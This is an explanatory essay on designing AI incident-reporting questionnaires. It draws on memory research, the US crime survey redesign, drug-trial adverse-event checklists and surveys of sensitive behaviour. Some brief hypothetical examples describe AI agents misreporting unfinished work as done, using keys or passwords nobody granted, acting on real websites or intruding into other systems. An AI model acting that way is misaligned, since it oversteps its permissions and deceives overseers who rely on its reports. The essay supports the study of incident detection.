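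The experiment probably overstates how well category names work as cues, because the students had learned the words together with those names. An engineer who remembers the week the test environment broke didn't learn of it under a category name, so the name of a project, a tool or a colleague might work better.

Everyone then took a second test with the category names. Students who had started with blank lines now recalled more words on every list except the one with 12 words in three categories, but they never caught up with students who had the names from the start. A questionnaire that opens with "Tell us about any incidents" and lists the types of incident only afterward could miss some events in the same way. Starting with the open question may still be worthwhile, because it can bring up events that nobody thought to put on the list.

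### How examples can block other memories

Category names can help people recall a list, but showing them some of the items can hinder their recall of the rest. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologist Norman Slamecka gave some participants half of the words they had studied as cues. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than participants who received no cues. Psychologists call this part-list cuing impairment.

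Roediger found the same effect in lists arranged by category (*Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*). People who saw the category names plus some of the words recalled fewer of the other words than people who saw only the names. He proposed that showing an item strengthens it in memory and makes related items harder to recall. Showing one word from each category usually helps compared with no cues, because it brings the whole category to mind, but showing several more reduces recall of the remaining words.

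In later experiments, part-list cues have harmed recall, improved it or made no difference, depending on how people had studied the list and whether they could still remember the setting in which they learned it.

These results suggest that an incident form should name a kind of event and give at most one example. Examples probably interfere most with recall when a company's form reprints incidents its own staff have already logged, because staff remember those alongside the incidents they have yet to report. Famous incidents at other labs should interfere less, because an engineer has no memories of them that could compete with her own experience. A dramatic example may still lead her to think that only dramatic events count.

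### What a short list hides

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one to test whether people notice what a list leaves out. Their tree divided the reasons a car might fail to start into six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

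*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account of the experiment, gives the figures. The 93 people who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, to which the first group had assigned a total of 39%. If the second group had fully allowed for the missing branches, it would have put about 46.8% under "other", but it put only 14.0% there. A third group saw a tree without the other three named branches and put 22.7% under "other", compared with the 61.1% that would have accounted for the missing branches.

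Even professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years in the trade, underestimated how much the shortened tree left out. They put 21.5% under "other", when the answers of colleagues who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same shortened tree moved about 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference could be due to chance.

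In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, traced the error mainly to unlisted causes not coming to mind, and partly to uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs in. They also tested whether people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and found no sign of this. A warning that the list is incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough. The original instructions already told participants that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

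The experiment suggests that an "Other, please specify" box will not make up for an incident type missing from the list. However, it measured estimates rather than memories of personal experience. An engineer who spent a weekend dealing with a rogue agent will probably report it wherever the form leaves room, but a minor incident of an unlisted type is much more likely to go unreported. A lack of entries for an unlisted type is therefore almost no evidence of how common it is.

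### The crime survey that changed its questions

The best field evidence comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which counts crimes whether or not the victims told the police. Its interviewers question about 100,000 Americans in 50,000 households each year. A review in the 1970s concluded that people were forgetting incidents and interpreting the questions differently. The survey's sponsors redesigned it and, from January 1992 to June 1993, used the old version with half the sample and the new version with the other half.

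In the old version, interviewers asked, for example, whether anyone had beaten the respondent up, attacked them or hit them with something. In the new one, they listed kinds of weapon and attack, then places (at work, in a laundry room, in a car park), and then kinds of offender, and reminded respondents that people often don't think of incidents committed by someone they know. They asked respondents to mention an event even if unsure it was a crime. Interviewers also did more of the interviews by telephone, using software that made sure they read out every cue.

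Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor compared the two halves in *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates* (1997). The table gives 1992 rates per 1,000 people for the first four crimes and per 1,000 households for the rest.

| Crime | Old questions | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 0.7 | 1.8 | +157% |
| Simple assault | 16.5 | 28.9 | +75% |
| Aggravated assault | 9.0 | 11.1 | +23% |
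| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | Not significant |
| Household theft | 195.5 | 248.2 | +27% |
| Household burglary | 48.9 | 58.6 | +20% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 20.1 | 18.5 | Not significant |

Violent crime as a whole rose by 49%. About four-fifths of the increase was simple assault, an attack without a weapon that causes minor injury or none. The rate for violence by someone the victim knew rose by about three-quarters, compared with about a third for violence by strangers. Violence that victims had not reported to the police rose far more than violence they had reported.

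Better questions hardly changed the number of robberies and car thefts people reported, because few had been missed before. People remember these crimes and know what to call them, and the owner of a stolen car will usually have dealt with the police and an insurer.

If all the extra reports were genuine, the old questions picked up at most 67% of violent crimes and 39% of rapes. These are upper limits because the new questions must also have missed some. The comparison cannot show whether the extra events happened, because that requires checking the reports against records.

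The new questions also changed how groups compared with each other. Reports of violence rose more among white respondents than black respondents, and more among people with higher incomes than among the poorest. In general, the increase was larger in groups that had traditionally reported less crime. Kindermann and colleagues suggest this may be because some groups experience more robbery and other unmistakable crimes, which the old questions already captured, though they say this needs more analysis. An AI incident questionnaire with cues could similarly raise the count most at companies whose incidents are mild or ambiguous, so a lab might appear to have become less safe than its rivals when only the questionnaire had changed.

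### One answer for each cue

In the 1992 version, respondents had to hold a long string of cues in mind because interviewers read out the whole string before taking a single answer. In the survey's second redesign, the research company Westat broke the strings into short yes-or-no questions and compared the result with the existing version in a large national field test.

In *National Crime Victimization Survey Redesign*, Edwards, Cantor and colleagues (2023) report that people who received the new version said yes to 50% more of the sets of screening questions. These respondents also described more incidents, and those incidents were at least as likely as before to qualify as crimes within the survey's scope. That is encouraging, since one would expect extra prompting to bring in more irrelevant material. However, the test covered only whether the incidents fitted the definitions, and nobody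 checked whether they had happened.

The team did not intend to raise most of the crime rates, because a jump would break a series that goes back decades, but Edwards and colleagues concede that avoiding this "may be nearly impossible". They expect noticeable changes for robbery, burglary, simple assault and the theft of low-value items. Vandalism, which the older list of basic crime types left out, was the second most common property crime once interviewers asked about it. When the team changed the order of the theft questions, reports of attempted car theft rose sharply. Attempted crimes are the survey's equivalent of near misses, so a count of AI near misses might be just as sensitive to question order.

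It is too early to know how large the effects are in the real survey. According to its *Overview of the NCVS Instrument Redesign*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran both versions side by side in 2024 and switched to the new one in 2025, but it has not set dates for releasing the data. Its published figures for 2024 come from the old version.

### Describing an act instead of naming it

Question writers can also describe what happened without naming the offence. Researchers call such questions behaviourally specific. Fisher and Cullen (2000), in *Measuring the Sexual Victimization of Women*, explain that describing an act in graphic language cues memory. Respondents also don't have to decide whether their experience meets a legal definition.

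*The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (Fisher, Cullen and Turner, 2000) compared two telephone surveys of about 4,400 college women each. Interviewers asked a series of behaviourally specific questions in the main survey and used screening questions modelled on those of the national crime survey in the other. If a woman answered yes in either survey, interviewers asked detailed questions about the incident, and the researchers used those answers to classify it.

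In the main survey, 1.7% of the women had experienced a completed rape since the academic year began, against 0.16% in the comparison survey. For attempted rape, the figures were 1.1% and 0.18%. The comparison survey's rates were much lower even though it used the crime survey's newer wording, which had already more than doubled the measured rate of rape. A large improvement in a question therefore doesn't show that it now finds most of the events.

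The result cannot be attributed to any one phrase, because the two surveys differed in their whole approach to screening. Fisher (2009), in *Effects of Survey Question Wording on Rape Estimates*, describes the design as quasi-experimental. Women in the main survey heard more questions about sexual victimisation, so they had more chances to remember something and more time to decide whether to mention it.

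For AI incidents, the equivalent of a legal label is a phrase like "loss of control" or "unauthorised action". A behaviourally specific question would be "During a test, did a model submit a form on a real website?" or "Did a model use a password or key that nobody had given it for the task?" An engineer can answer these without first deciding how serious the event was. But each question covers a narrow range of behaviour, so a form needs many questions, and the fault-tree experiment's finding about missing branches applies to any behaviour the form's writer did not think of.

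### Illustrations and lists

A form can list examples within one question or ask about each example separately. In the question "Did any of your systems do something nobody had asked for, such as sending an email or deleting a file?", the examples illustrate a category, and an engineer gives one answer for the whole category. If the form instead has separate lines for sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase, she has to answer each one.

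The choice of examples matters because examples influence what people think a question covers. Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues tested this with questions about food in *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* (2014). Respondents reported eating more of a type of food when the examples were items people eat often than when they were items people seldom eat. Atypical examples changed the answers more than typical ones, probably because people think of typical items anyway.

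A field experiment with 2,137 adults in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, led to a similar conclusion. The researchers predicted from laboratory work on part-list cues that examples would help when they point to kinds of event that people find hard to recall, and might do harm when they point to obvious ones. The results, reported in *Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires*, broadly fitted this prediction.

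Together, these studies support using examples that are common but easy to overlook. "Data breach" is a poor example for an AI incident form because every respondent will think of it anyway. A better example is a model that reported finishing work it had not done, because many respondents will have seen this happen but few would have called it an incident.

A list that people answer item by item relies less on what they can think of themselves. Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues compared open and closed questions and found that people asked an open question tended to leave out foods they would have reported from a list. The format of the list also matters. *Merely incidental effects of response format on self reported behavior* cites a 1994 postal questionnaire experiment by Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn, in which people endorsed more items when they answered yes or no to each one than when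 they were told to select all that apply.

With a select-all list, an empty box can mean that the event didn't happen or that the respondent never read that line. Requiring a yes or no for each item removes the second possibility, or at least forces the respondent to give a false answer instead of leaving a blank. Some of the additional yeses this format produces may come from people who tend to agree with any item they are shown. The medical trials that compared checklists with open questions have the same problem.

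### When splitting a question does harm

Dividing a question into narrower ones worked for the crime survey, but it can make numerical answers less accurate. *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports* (2000), by Robert Belli, Norbert Schwarz, Eleanor Singer and Jennifer Talarico, compared people's estimates of how many telephone calls they had made with records of the calls. Asking separately about different types of call raised the totals and made them less accurate.

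A likely reason is that people tend to overestimate small numbers. Suppose a model took 12 unapproved shortcuts in a quarter, three with each of four tools. An engineer asked for the total might guess 10. If she is asked about each tool and guesses four every time, her total is 16. Splitting the question into more categories adds more of these small overestimates to the total. People may also count an event twice if it fits two categories.

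Geeta Menon's *Are the Parts Better than the Whole?* (1997) helps explain when splitting a question is useful. Separate questions give people cues they would otherwise lack for remembering things they do irregularly. When people do something regularly, they already know roughly how often, and splitting the question interferes with a good estimate.

Serious AI incidents are irregular and differ from each other, so separate questions should help people recall them. The crime survey avoids much of the inflation in totals by asking respondents who answer yes to say when the event occurred and what happened. The second redesign also gave interviewers a set procedure for identifying duplicates. People don't individually remember frequent, nearly identical failures, such as a coding agent requesting a permission it doesn't need. A company that wants to know how many of these occurred should count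 them in its logs.

### Calendars

Some cues come from a person's own life and are unrelated to the kind of event the survey asks about. In an event history calendar, the interviewer and respondent fill in a grid of months with events such as house moves, jobs and births, then use these to recall and date other events. Someone who cannot say when she was off sick may remember that it was just after she changed jobs.

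Belli, William Shay and Frank Stafford tested this method against an ordinary list of questions in *Event History Calendars and Question List Surveys* (2001). They assigned participants in a long-running American household survey to one method or the other, then compared the answers with what the same people had reported closer to the time. The calendar gave better reports of house moves, income, and weeks spent unemployed or off work through illness. It did not improve every kind of report, and it led people to overstate how many jobs they had held.

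An AI company could build such a calendar before the interview, since its model releases, test runs, outages and staff changes already have dates. An engineer who remembers the week the test environment broke would see that week on the calendar. The method should help most when someone remembers an event in terms that no incident form would use, because category names are poor cues for such events. However, it takes longer than a checklist, and the evidence for it comes from people describing their own lives. It hasn't been tested on events in a team's shared work.

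### When an organisation answers

In all these experiments, people answered for themselves or their households. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey is closer to an AI incident questionnaire. Each year, interviewers speak to the person most responsible for cyber security at each of a random sample of businesses and charities. They go through a list of attack types, including fraudulent emails, malicious software and unauthorised access by staff, and ask which ones the organisation has identified in the past 12 months.

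In recent years, between a third and a half of businesses have reported at least one breach or attack, most often phishing, meaning fraudulent emails or websites that try to trick staff. The overall figure therefore depends largely on the phishing line in the list. If interviewers said that an email counts even if nobody clicked on it, many more small firms could truthfully say yes. If the line covered only emails that had fooled someone, the national rate would drop without any change in the number of attacks. An AI questionnaire would have the same problem with a line such as "a model attempted an action outside its task", which might account for most of the total.

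The survey also shows the limits of asking one person, since a head of security can report only what she has learned from colleagues or software. In an AI company, knowledge of incidents may be split among the teams that run tests, handle customers' complaints and monitor internal use.

The survey's yearly results don't reliably show the effect of changing the list, because the attacks also change from year to year. Isolating that effect requires giving a random half of the organisations the old list and the rest the new one in the same year, following the crime survey's approach. An AI incident database that plans to revise its form could do this cheaply, but because there are only a few large labs, it would have to assign teams or operators rather than whole companies.

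### Clearer meaning or better memory

The gain was larger for events that were easier to miss. In the laboratory, giving people the category names raised the number of words they recalled correctly by 13% for the list with six categories and by 126% for the list with 48. In the crime survey, the gain was smaller for events that more closely resembled what people already pictured as a crime. The new questions made no clear difference to the number of robberies people reported, but they raised reports of simple assault by three-quarters and more than doubled reports of rape. Behaviourally specific questions then produced about ten times as many reports of completed rape as the crime survey's wording.

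None of the field studies can show exactly how much of these gains came from clearer meaning and how much from better memory. Only Tulving and Pearlstone isolated the effect of memory, because their students knew exactly what counted. The 1992 redesign simultaneously added cues, clarified the scope and changed how interviewers worked. The pattern of its results fits either explanation, because a shove from a relative is easier to forget than a robbery and also less likely to seem like a crime to the victim.

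In the college surveys, women did not consider the event a rape in nearly half of the incidents that the researchers classified as completed rapes. If the comparison survey had missed only those incidents, it should have found a rate of about 0.8%, half of the main survey's 1.7%. It found 0.16%. Labels would therefore explain a twofold difference, leaving a further fivefold difference to other causes, such as better cues, more questions or a greater willingness to answer. This calculation is crude because the comparison questions did not rely on the word "rape" alone, but it suggests that a definition printed at the top of a form would still leave many incidents unreported.

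At an AI lab, where staff can look things up but have no settled idea of what an incident is, clarifying what counts is likely to account for a larger share of any gain than it did in the crime survey. A lab could test this by giving some teams a definition, some a set of cues, some both and some neither. If the definition alone raised the number of valid reports from 20 to 32 and the cues alone raised it only to 24, the lab could conclude that its engineers had mostly remembered the events but had not realised the lab wanted them reported.

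## Medical trials that compared checklists with open questions

Drug trials offer the most direct tests of checklists, because trial staff have to ask patients about side effects and choose how to ask. They record adverse events, which are unwelcome changes in health after someone takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused them. Often only the patient knows about a headache or a bout of nausea, and she has to decide whether it is worth mentioning. The trial's doctors work out the cause later.

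An engineer who sees a model behave oddly is in a similar position. She may not know whether the model, a software bug or a colleague's change to the test caused the behavior, and she has to judge whether anyone would want to hear about it. Drug trials also have an advantage over the crime survey because many include a placebo group, which shows how many events people would report if the drug did nothing.

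### One trial, three forms

In 2006, Stephen Bent, Amy Padula and Andrew Avins published a randomised trial of ways to ask about adverse events. The participants were 214 men with enlarged prostates who had joined a study of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy. Every man took a placebo for the first month without knowing it, then filled in one of three forms. One form asked whether he had had "any significant medical problem" since his last visit. Another asked whether a medical problem had limited his usual activities for more than a day. The third listed 53 symptoms, grouped by part of the body, and asked whether he had experienced any of them.

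In *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018), 77% of the men given the checklist reported at least one event, compared with 14% and 13% of those asked the two open questions. The 74 men with the checklist reported 238 events, while the two groups of 70 men with open questions reported 11 and 14. Per man, the checklist group reported about 20 times as many events as the group asked about significant problems.

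Saw palmetto cannot have caused any of these events, because nobody had taken it yet. The forms also set different thresholds for what to report. A man with a mild headache could truthfully say no to "any significant medical problem" and yes to "headache", so the trial cannot separate the effect of listing symptoms from the effect of dropping the word "significant". Allen and colleagues report no comparison of severity between the three groups, so it is unclear how many of the extra events mattered.

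In *Adverse Events*, an editorial in the same issue, Ioannidis, Mulrow and Goodman (2006) asked where the side-effect rates in drug leaflets come from. On Bent's figures, a leaflet could truthfully report that either 14% or 77% of men had an adverse event on the same inert pill, depending on how the men were asked.

### What 33 studies agree on

In a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, Allen and colleagues found 33 studies that compared ways of asking about adverse events. In nearly all of them, specific questions brought out more events than general ones. The table shows four studies that randomly assigned people to an open form or a checklist.

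| Who answered | Reported any event, open form | Reported any event, checklist | Events per person, open form | Events per person, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men taking a placebo, 2006 | 14% and 13% (two questions) | 77% | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Employees of a research company in Switzerland, 1975 | 41% and 36% (two forms) | 89% | 0.6 and 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Italian patients taking two blood-pressure drugs, 1984 | 45% and 57% (by drug) | 65% and 69% (by drug) | 4.7 | 13.3 |
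| Healthy American volunteers, 1987 | 80% | 93% | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The checklist raised the share of people reporting any event by 12 to 64 percentage points. The review's summary gives 0.12 to 0.64 as a range of risk ratios, but these figures match the differences between percentages in its tables. The actual ratios run from about 0.17 to 0.87, so between about a sixth and seven-eighths as many people reported an event on an open form as on a checklist.

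Some of the Swiss employees received a form with three blank lines and others a form with ten, but those given ten lines did not report more symptoms. A bigger text box on an AI incident form would probably not get people to report more either.

In a 1974 study, 60 arthritis patients reported listed side effects more often with a checklist, but reported unlisted ones more often in answer to an open question. The researchers did not assign patients to the two methods at random, but their result is consistent with that of the fault-tree experiment.

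In a trial with depressed adolescents, researchers switched partway through from waiting for reports of self-harm to asking about it every week with a standard scale. The share of patients with recorded non-suicidal self-injury rose from 2% to 18%, while the number of suicide attempts showed no clear change. As in the crime survey, better questions made the least difference for the events that were hardest to overlook. With weekly questions, researchers also learned of events sooner, after a median of two weeks instead of five.

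The direction of the effect is well supported, because it recurs across many illnesses and five decades, but its size is much less certain. Allen and colleagues judged the studies too different to pool and did not formally grade the evidence. In 25 of the 33 studies, researchers questioned the same people in more than one way, so an earlier question could prompt answers to a later one. Studies that found no difference may not have been published. None of the studies had a true record of what the patients had experienced.

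The closest thing to such a record comes from a Dutch study in which 78 people with diabetes wrote down their symptoms every day for three months. Some of them then filled in a checklist covering the whole period. The checklist captured only 33% of the kinds of side effect in their diaries, and only 51% of the kinds reported on the checklist had appeared in the diaries. Some of the mismatches may be due to gaps in the diaries, but the result suggests that a checklist filled in after three months is a poor substitute for same-day notes.

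### Do checklists mostly collect trivia?

Critics of checklists argue that the extra reports are mostly minor complaints or ailments unrelated to the drug, and that some patients agree to almost any symptom they are shown. There is some evidence that the extra reports are more minor. Ten studies that questioned the same people in more than one way also looked at the nature of the events, and in six of them the events patients mentioned in answer to an open question were the more severe or bothersome ones.

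But specific questions can uncover more important events even when they lower the average importance of the events reported. In a 2004 study, clinicians interviewed the parents of 59 children taking psychiatric drugs. General questions produced 48 events. Another 18 questions about known side effects added 16, and 24 questions that went through the body part by part added 129. The clinicians considered 31% of the events from the general questions clinically relevant, compared with 12% and 15% of those added by the two later sets. The last set added 19 of the 37 clinically relevant events and 6 of the 17 severe ones. Together, the extra questions more than doubled the number of relevant events, though they reduced the relevant share from 31% to about 19%.

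In a 1992 study of psychiatric patients, too, the events reported in answer to general questions were more distressing on average, but the checklist brought out 61% of the events rated severe or very severe. Among 415 people with migraine, 31 described a side effect as severe on a checklist after not mentioning it in answer to an open question. Open questions did better in a study of patients with high blood pressure, where only 18% of the symptoms that bothered people most were first reported on the checklist. However, that checklist had only four symptoms, so it could hardly have added many.

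Placebo groups help test whether the extra events are related to the drug. In 1970, researchers gave 24 medical students either pentagastrin, a drug that stimulates the stomach, or salt water. When asked to describe any unusual sensation, students mentioned an average of 2.1 symptoms after the drug and none after the salt water. When they were asked about particular symptoms, the averages were 3.2 and 1. The specific questions added about one symptom per person in both groups, so most of the additional symptoms probably had nothing to do with the drug.

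Another 1970 study, of 123 patients with anxiety or depression, had the opposite result. Open questions showed no difference in side effects between the drugs and placebo, while a checklist showed a statistically significant one. At least some of the extra reports must have been real side effects that patients had not mentioned.

In a later analysis of several trials, the ratio of reports on the drug to reports on placebo was higher for 22 of 29 kinds of event when patients described events in their own words than when they used checklists, though most of these differences between the methods could have been due to chance. But checklists showed a significant difference between drug and placebo for nine kinds of event, compared with five for open reporting.

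These results are compatible. Suppose a trial has 200 people in each group. When asked an open question, 10 people on the drug and 4 on placebo report dizziness. When given a checklist, 60 on the drug and 40 on placebo report it. The ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.5 because the checklist picks up ordinary dizziness in both groups. But the difference between 10 and 4 could easily be chance, while the difference between 60 and 40 probably isn't. A checklist can therefore add a lot of noise and still make a real effect easier to detect. Other trials that compared treatments gave conflicting results, and Allen and colleagues drew no conclusion about which method is better at distinguishing between treatments.

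*Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events* describes a survey in which former hospital patients made 1,011 reports when interviewers prompted them. Physicians rejected fairly few of these, discarding 10% for lack of evidence and 7% because the underlying disease was to blame. They accepted 88% of the reports that came from questions about particular areas of care and 87% of those from questions about particular symptoms. A broader question about complications after discharge produced 54 reports, of which they accepted five. The comparison is not a fair one, because the broad question came last and could only collect what the others had missed. The survey does show that specific questions need not produce large numbers of worthless reports, although an accepted report could still be minor.

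### Filtering afterwards

The usual reply to the objection is correct that reviewers can discard a trivial report but cannot recover an event that nobody reported. However, reviewing takes time. Suppose an open question at an AI lab brings in 30 reports, of which 20 are real incidents, while a checklist brings in 200, of which 40 are real. At 15 minutes a report, reviewers would spend 7.5 hours on the open-question reports and 50 hours on the checklist reports, or a little over two extra hours for each of the 20 additional incidents. That time is well spent if one of those incidents is an intrusion into another company's systems, but hard to justify if they are all failed file saves.

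Filtering also depends on detail. A reviewer cannot assess a tick beside "used a credential without permission" without knowing when it happened, which model was involved and where to find the transcript. If a lab publishes the number of ticks before anyone has checked them, readers cannot do the filtering themselves.

The people who do the extra work may resist it even when it is useful. In the study of children on psychiatric drugs, 70% of clinicians thought the questions about each part of the body were too detailed, and 74% thought they took too long. Only 28% called them very useful, although the questions had uncovered about half of the clinically relevant events. Among parents, 66% found them very useful, but those paid to take part were more satisfied than those who were not.

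### When doctors do the reporting

Patients report on their own bodies. Doctors report on events at work, sometimes including their own mistakes, which makes them more like engineers.

*Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events* (1993) covers 3,146 admissions to a teaching hospital over four months. Junior doctors reported adverse events through the hospital's email system, and reviewers separately searched the patients' records. The doctors identified 89 events and the reviewers 85, but only 41 patients appeared on both lists. If each event involved one patient, the two lists together contain 133 events, and the formula for estimating a total from two incomplete lists gives 89 × 85 ÷ 41, or about 185. This formula tends to underestimate the total, so each method would have found at most a little under half of the events.

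The doctors' reports cost about $15,000 to collect, and the record review cost about $54,000. The events doctors reported were also more often preventable than those found by the record review (62.5% against 32%), perhaps because the people treating a patient know what they could have done differently. An AI lab could expect a similar division, with staff explaining how incidents happened and a log review finding incidents that staff missed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who received no special request, so it cannot show how much the email system added.

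Saul Weingart and his colleagues at a Boston hospital compared active questioning with the ordinary reporting system. Fellow doctors interviewed junior doctors in confidence during morning rounds, and the team also asked for events by email. Over 12 weeks they collected 100 adverse events, potential adverse events and other problems with care, involving 79 patients. According to *Confidential interviews find more adverse events*, this approach was more likely than the hospital's routine procedures to identify adverse events. The interviews combined a direct request, a colleague as interviewer and a promise of confidentiality, so any of these could explain the gain.

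Junior doctors at another hospital, Westchester Medical Center in New York, already used a computer program every day to hand over their patients. *Physician Reporting of Clinically Significant Events Via a Computerized Patient Sign-Out System* (2012) describes how the hospital added a reporting module to that program in 2009, with a list of 13 kinds of event. Engineers have similar routines, such as closing a test run or handing over an on-call shift. A short list built into those routines would reach them while they still remembered the event clearly.

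### Training, forms and reminders

The largest gain in reporting among doctors came from educational visits. *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial that covered all the National Health System's doctors in northern Portugal. The researchers assigned doctors to groups by area so that trained doctors would not influence untrained colleagues nearby. They offered 1,388 doctors in four areas a one-hour visit designed to address knowledge gaps found in an earlier study. Another 5,063 doctors in 11 areas received no visit.

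The visits raised reporting about tenfold, although the plausible range is roughly fourfold to 28-fold. Before the visits, doctors in those four areas filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, and the visits added about 90. Even after that increase, the average doctor would file only about one report every ten years.

The Portuguese figures are also relevant to the objection about trivia. Only about a third of the additional reports described serious reactions, compared with 57% of these doctors' reports before the visits. But the additional reports were no less likely to describe a real reaction to the drug, which was very likely the cause in 72% of them and 71% of the earlier reports.

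The effect was strongest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for a year. A lab that trains staff only when they join should expect much of the benefit to fade. Repeating the request every quarter would fit the Portuguese results better than an annual course.

Elsewhere the gains have been smaller. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025) summarises a 2024 Cochrane review of 15 studies with more than 60,000 participants. Training sessions combined with reporting forms and reminder cards tripled the number of reports. In a single study, a standard form that staff completed when a patient left hospital doubled the number. The reviewers had low certainty in both results, which also don't show how many reports described genuine reactions.

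Most letters and emails that only gave doctors information had no effect. The emails sent to the Boston doctors, however, asked what had gone wrong with their patients. Circulating an incident policy will probably have little effect unless the AI lab also asks each team what happened.

### From patients and doctors to engineers

An open question alone misses many adverse events, including some severe ones. *Patients' views of adverse events in primary and ambulatory care*, a systematic review, concludes that closed questions combined with space for free text seem to work best for patients. The same combination suits an AI incident form. The introductory wording matters too. In the 1992 psychiatric study, the interviewer opened by asking about "physical or health problems", and the researchers suspected that this led patients to leave out emotional and mental symptoms. An AI form headed "Security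 incidents" could similarly discourage reports of a model that lied about its work.

Without a common form, medical trials ask different kinds of questions about harm. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* reports a survey of researchers who test malaria drugs. Of 39 trials, 12 combined general and structured questions, 10 used only structured questions and 7 used only general ones. If AI labs also choose their own questions, differences between their incident counts will partly reflect differences in their questions.

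One reason patients don't report problems probably applies to engineers too. Allen and colleagues had earlier interviewed participants in African drug trials. Some left it to the clinicians to decide what was worth reporting, or thought a blood test would reveal more than their answers. An engineer may similarly assume the monitoring team has already seen an event in the logs.

Other features of drug trials do not apply to AI incident reporting. A patient usually loses nothing by reporting nausea, but a company that reports an intrusion may face an investigation. Even patients withhold embarrassing symptoms. In a study of a drug that can impair sexual function, 36% of the patients who described this problem in an interview had not reported it on a questionnaire, and some were secretly taking less of the drug because of it. Medicine also has long-established lists of symptoms, while a list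 of AI incident types may be missing an important one within months.

AI incidents are also much rarer than headaches, which makes mistaken answers more damaging. Suppose 100 engineers each answer a 20-item list and wrongly say yes to 1% of the items, producing 20 false reports. If they also report 100 real incidents, 83% of all the reports are real, but if they report only five, the share drops to 20%.

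An AI lab has no placebo group to reveal this error rate, but it could adapt a method from the drug trials, where some checklists included symptoms that the drug was very unlikely to cause. The lab could list a behaviour that its system could not have carried out, such as sending an email when the model had no network access. The number of engineers who reported that behaviour would give a rough idea of how many of the other answers were mistaken.

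## Peer comparison and questions that make admission easier

Cues and checklists do little to get a report from an engineer who remembers an incident but would rather not mention it. Survey researchers have long had the same problem when asking about fraud, drug use and cheating. In 1958 the sociologist Allen Barton parodied their solutions with ways to ask a man whether he had killed his wife. The interviewer might remark that many people were killing their wives these days, or first ask whether the man knew anyone who had done it.

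To make admission easier, questionnaires may tell people that an event is common, offer answers that make it look ordinary, or ask about colleagues. Some organisations show people how often they report compared with their peers. All of these methods could be described as peer comparison, but some produce only a percentage, not an incident that anyone could investigate.

### Saying that it happens to everyone

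Forgiving wording means saying that a behaviour is common or understandable before asking people about it. An AI lab might write, "Most teams that run agents have seen one take a step nobody asked for. Has this happened on your team?"

The evidence for this technique is weak. An online experiment published in 2012 varied the wording and context of several sensitive questions put to 1,176 people, and the effects were inconsistent across questions. Respondents' beliefs about the social norm had the strongest and most consistent effect on whether they admitted to something. One friendly sentence may be too little to change those beliefs. In 1990, Stanley Presser similarly found that changing the questions that came before one about voting did not reduce how often people claimed to have voted.

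*Minimizing social desirability bias in measuring sensitive topics* describes a test in which 220 mental health providers answered 15 pairs of similar questions about stigma towards the people they treat. The researchers compared how much the answers varied between the two wordings in each pair. Greater variety could mean that fewer people gave the same safe answer, but it could also mean that the softer question was vaguer, so this kind of test cannot show which wording gets more truthful answers.

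A forgiving sentence is easy to add, but it makes a factual claim, and the lab should be sure the claim is true. It could also backfire, because an engineer who reads that most teams have seen such behaviour may decide that her own case is too ordinary to report.

### What an answer scale implies

The answer options in a survey question can suggest a norm without stating one. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". For the others, the scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". On the first scale, 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours a day, compared with 38% on the second.

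Schwarz and colleagues (1991) explain that people assume the researcher knows how the behaviour is distributed, so they take the middle of the scale for the average and its ends for the extremes. Someone who doesn't know how many hours of television she watches, but thinks of herself as a fairly typical viewer, picks an answer near the middle.

An AI incident form that offers "0", "1", "2" and "3 or more" therefore makes three incidents look like a lot. Offering "0 to 10", "11 to 20" and "more than 20" makes ten look like few, and would probably produce higher numbers. Those numbers wouldn't make the report more complete, because the engineer would only be adjusting a guess, not remembering more incidents. Asking her to describe each incident avoids the problem, because the form then doesn't need a scale.

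A scale can still help with events that happened only once or twice. At a conference of behavioural researchers, 133 people answered questions about 25 questionable research practices, such as leaving out inconvenient data. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average. Those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0, and nearly two-thirds of their admissions were "once or twice". Apparently, some people with a single lapse answered "no" when the only other choice was "yes". The longer scale may also have made a single lapse seem mild compared with "frequently". A checklist of AI incidents might work better if it offered "never", "once" and "more than once" instead of yes and no.

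### Asking what colleagues do

The conference survey was a follow-up to a much larger one by researchers at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and MIT. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 replied anonymously. The larger survey covered ten practices, from leaving measurements out of a paper to falsifying data. For each one, respondents said whether they had done it, what percentage of other psychologists had, and what percentage of those who had done it would admit it.

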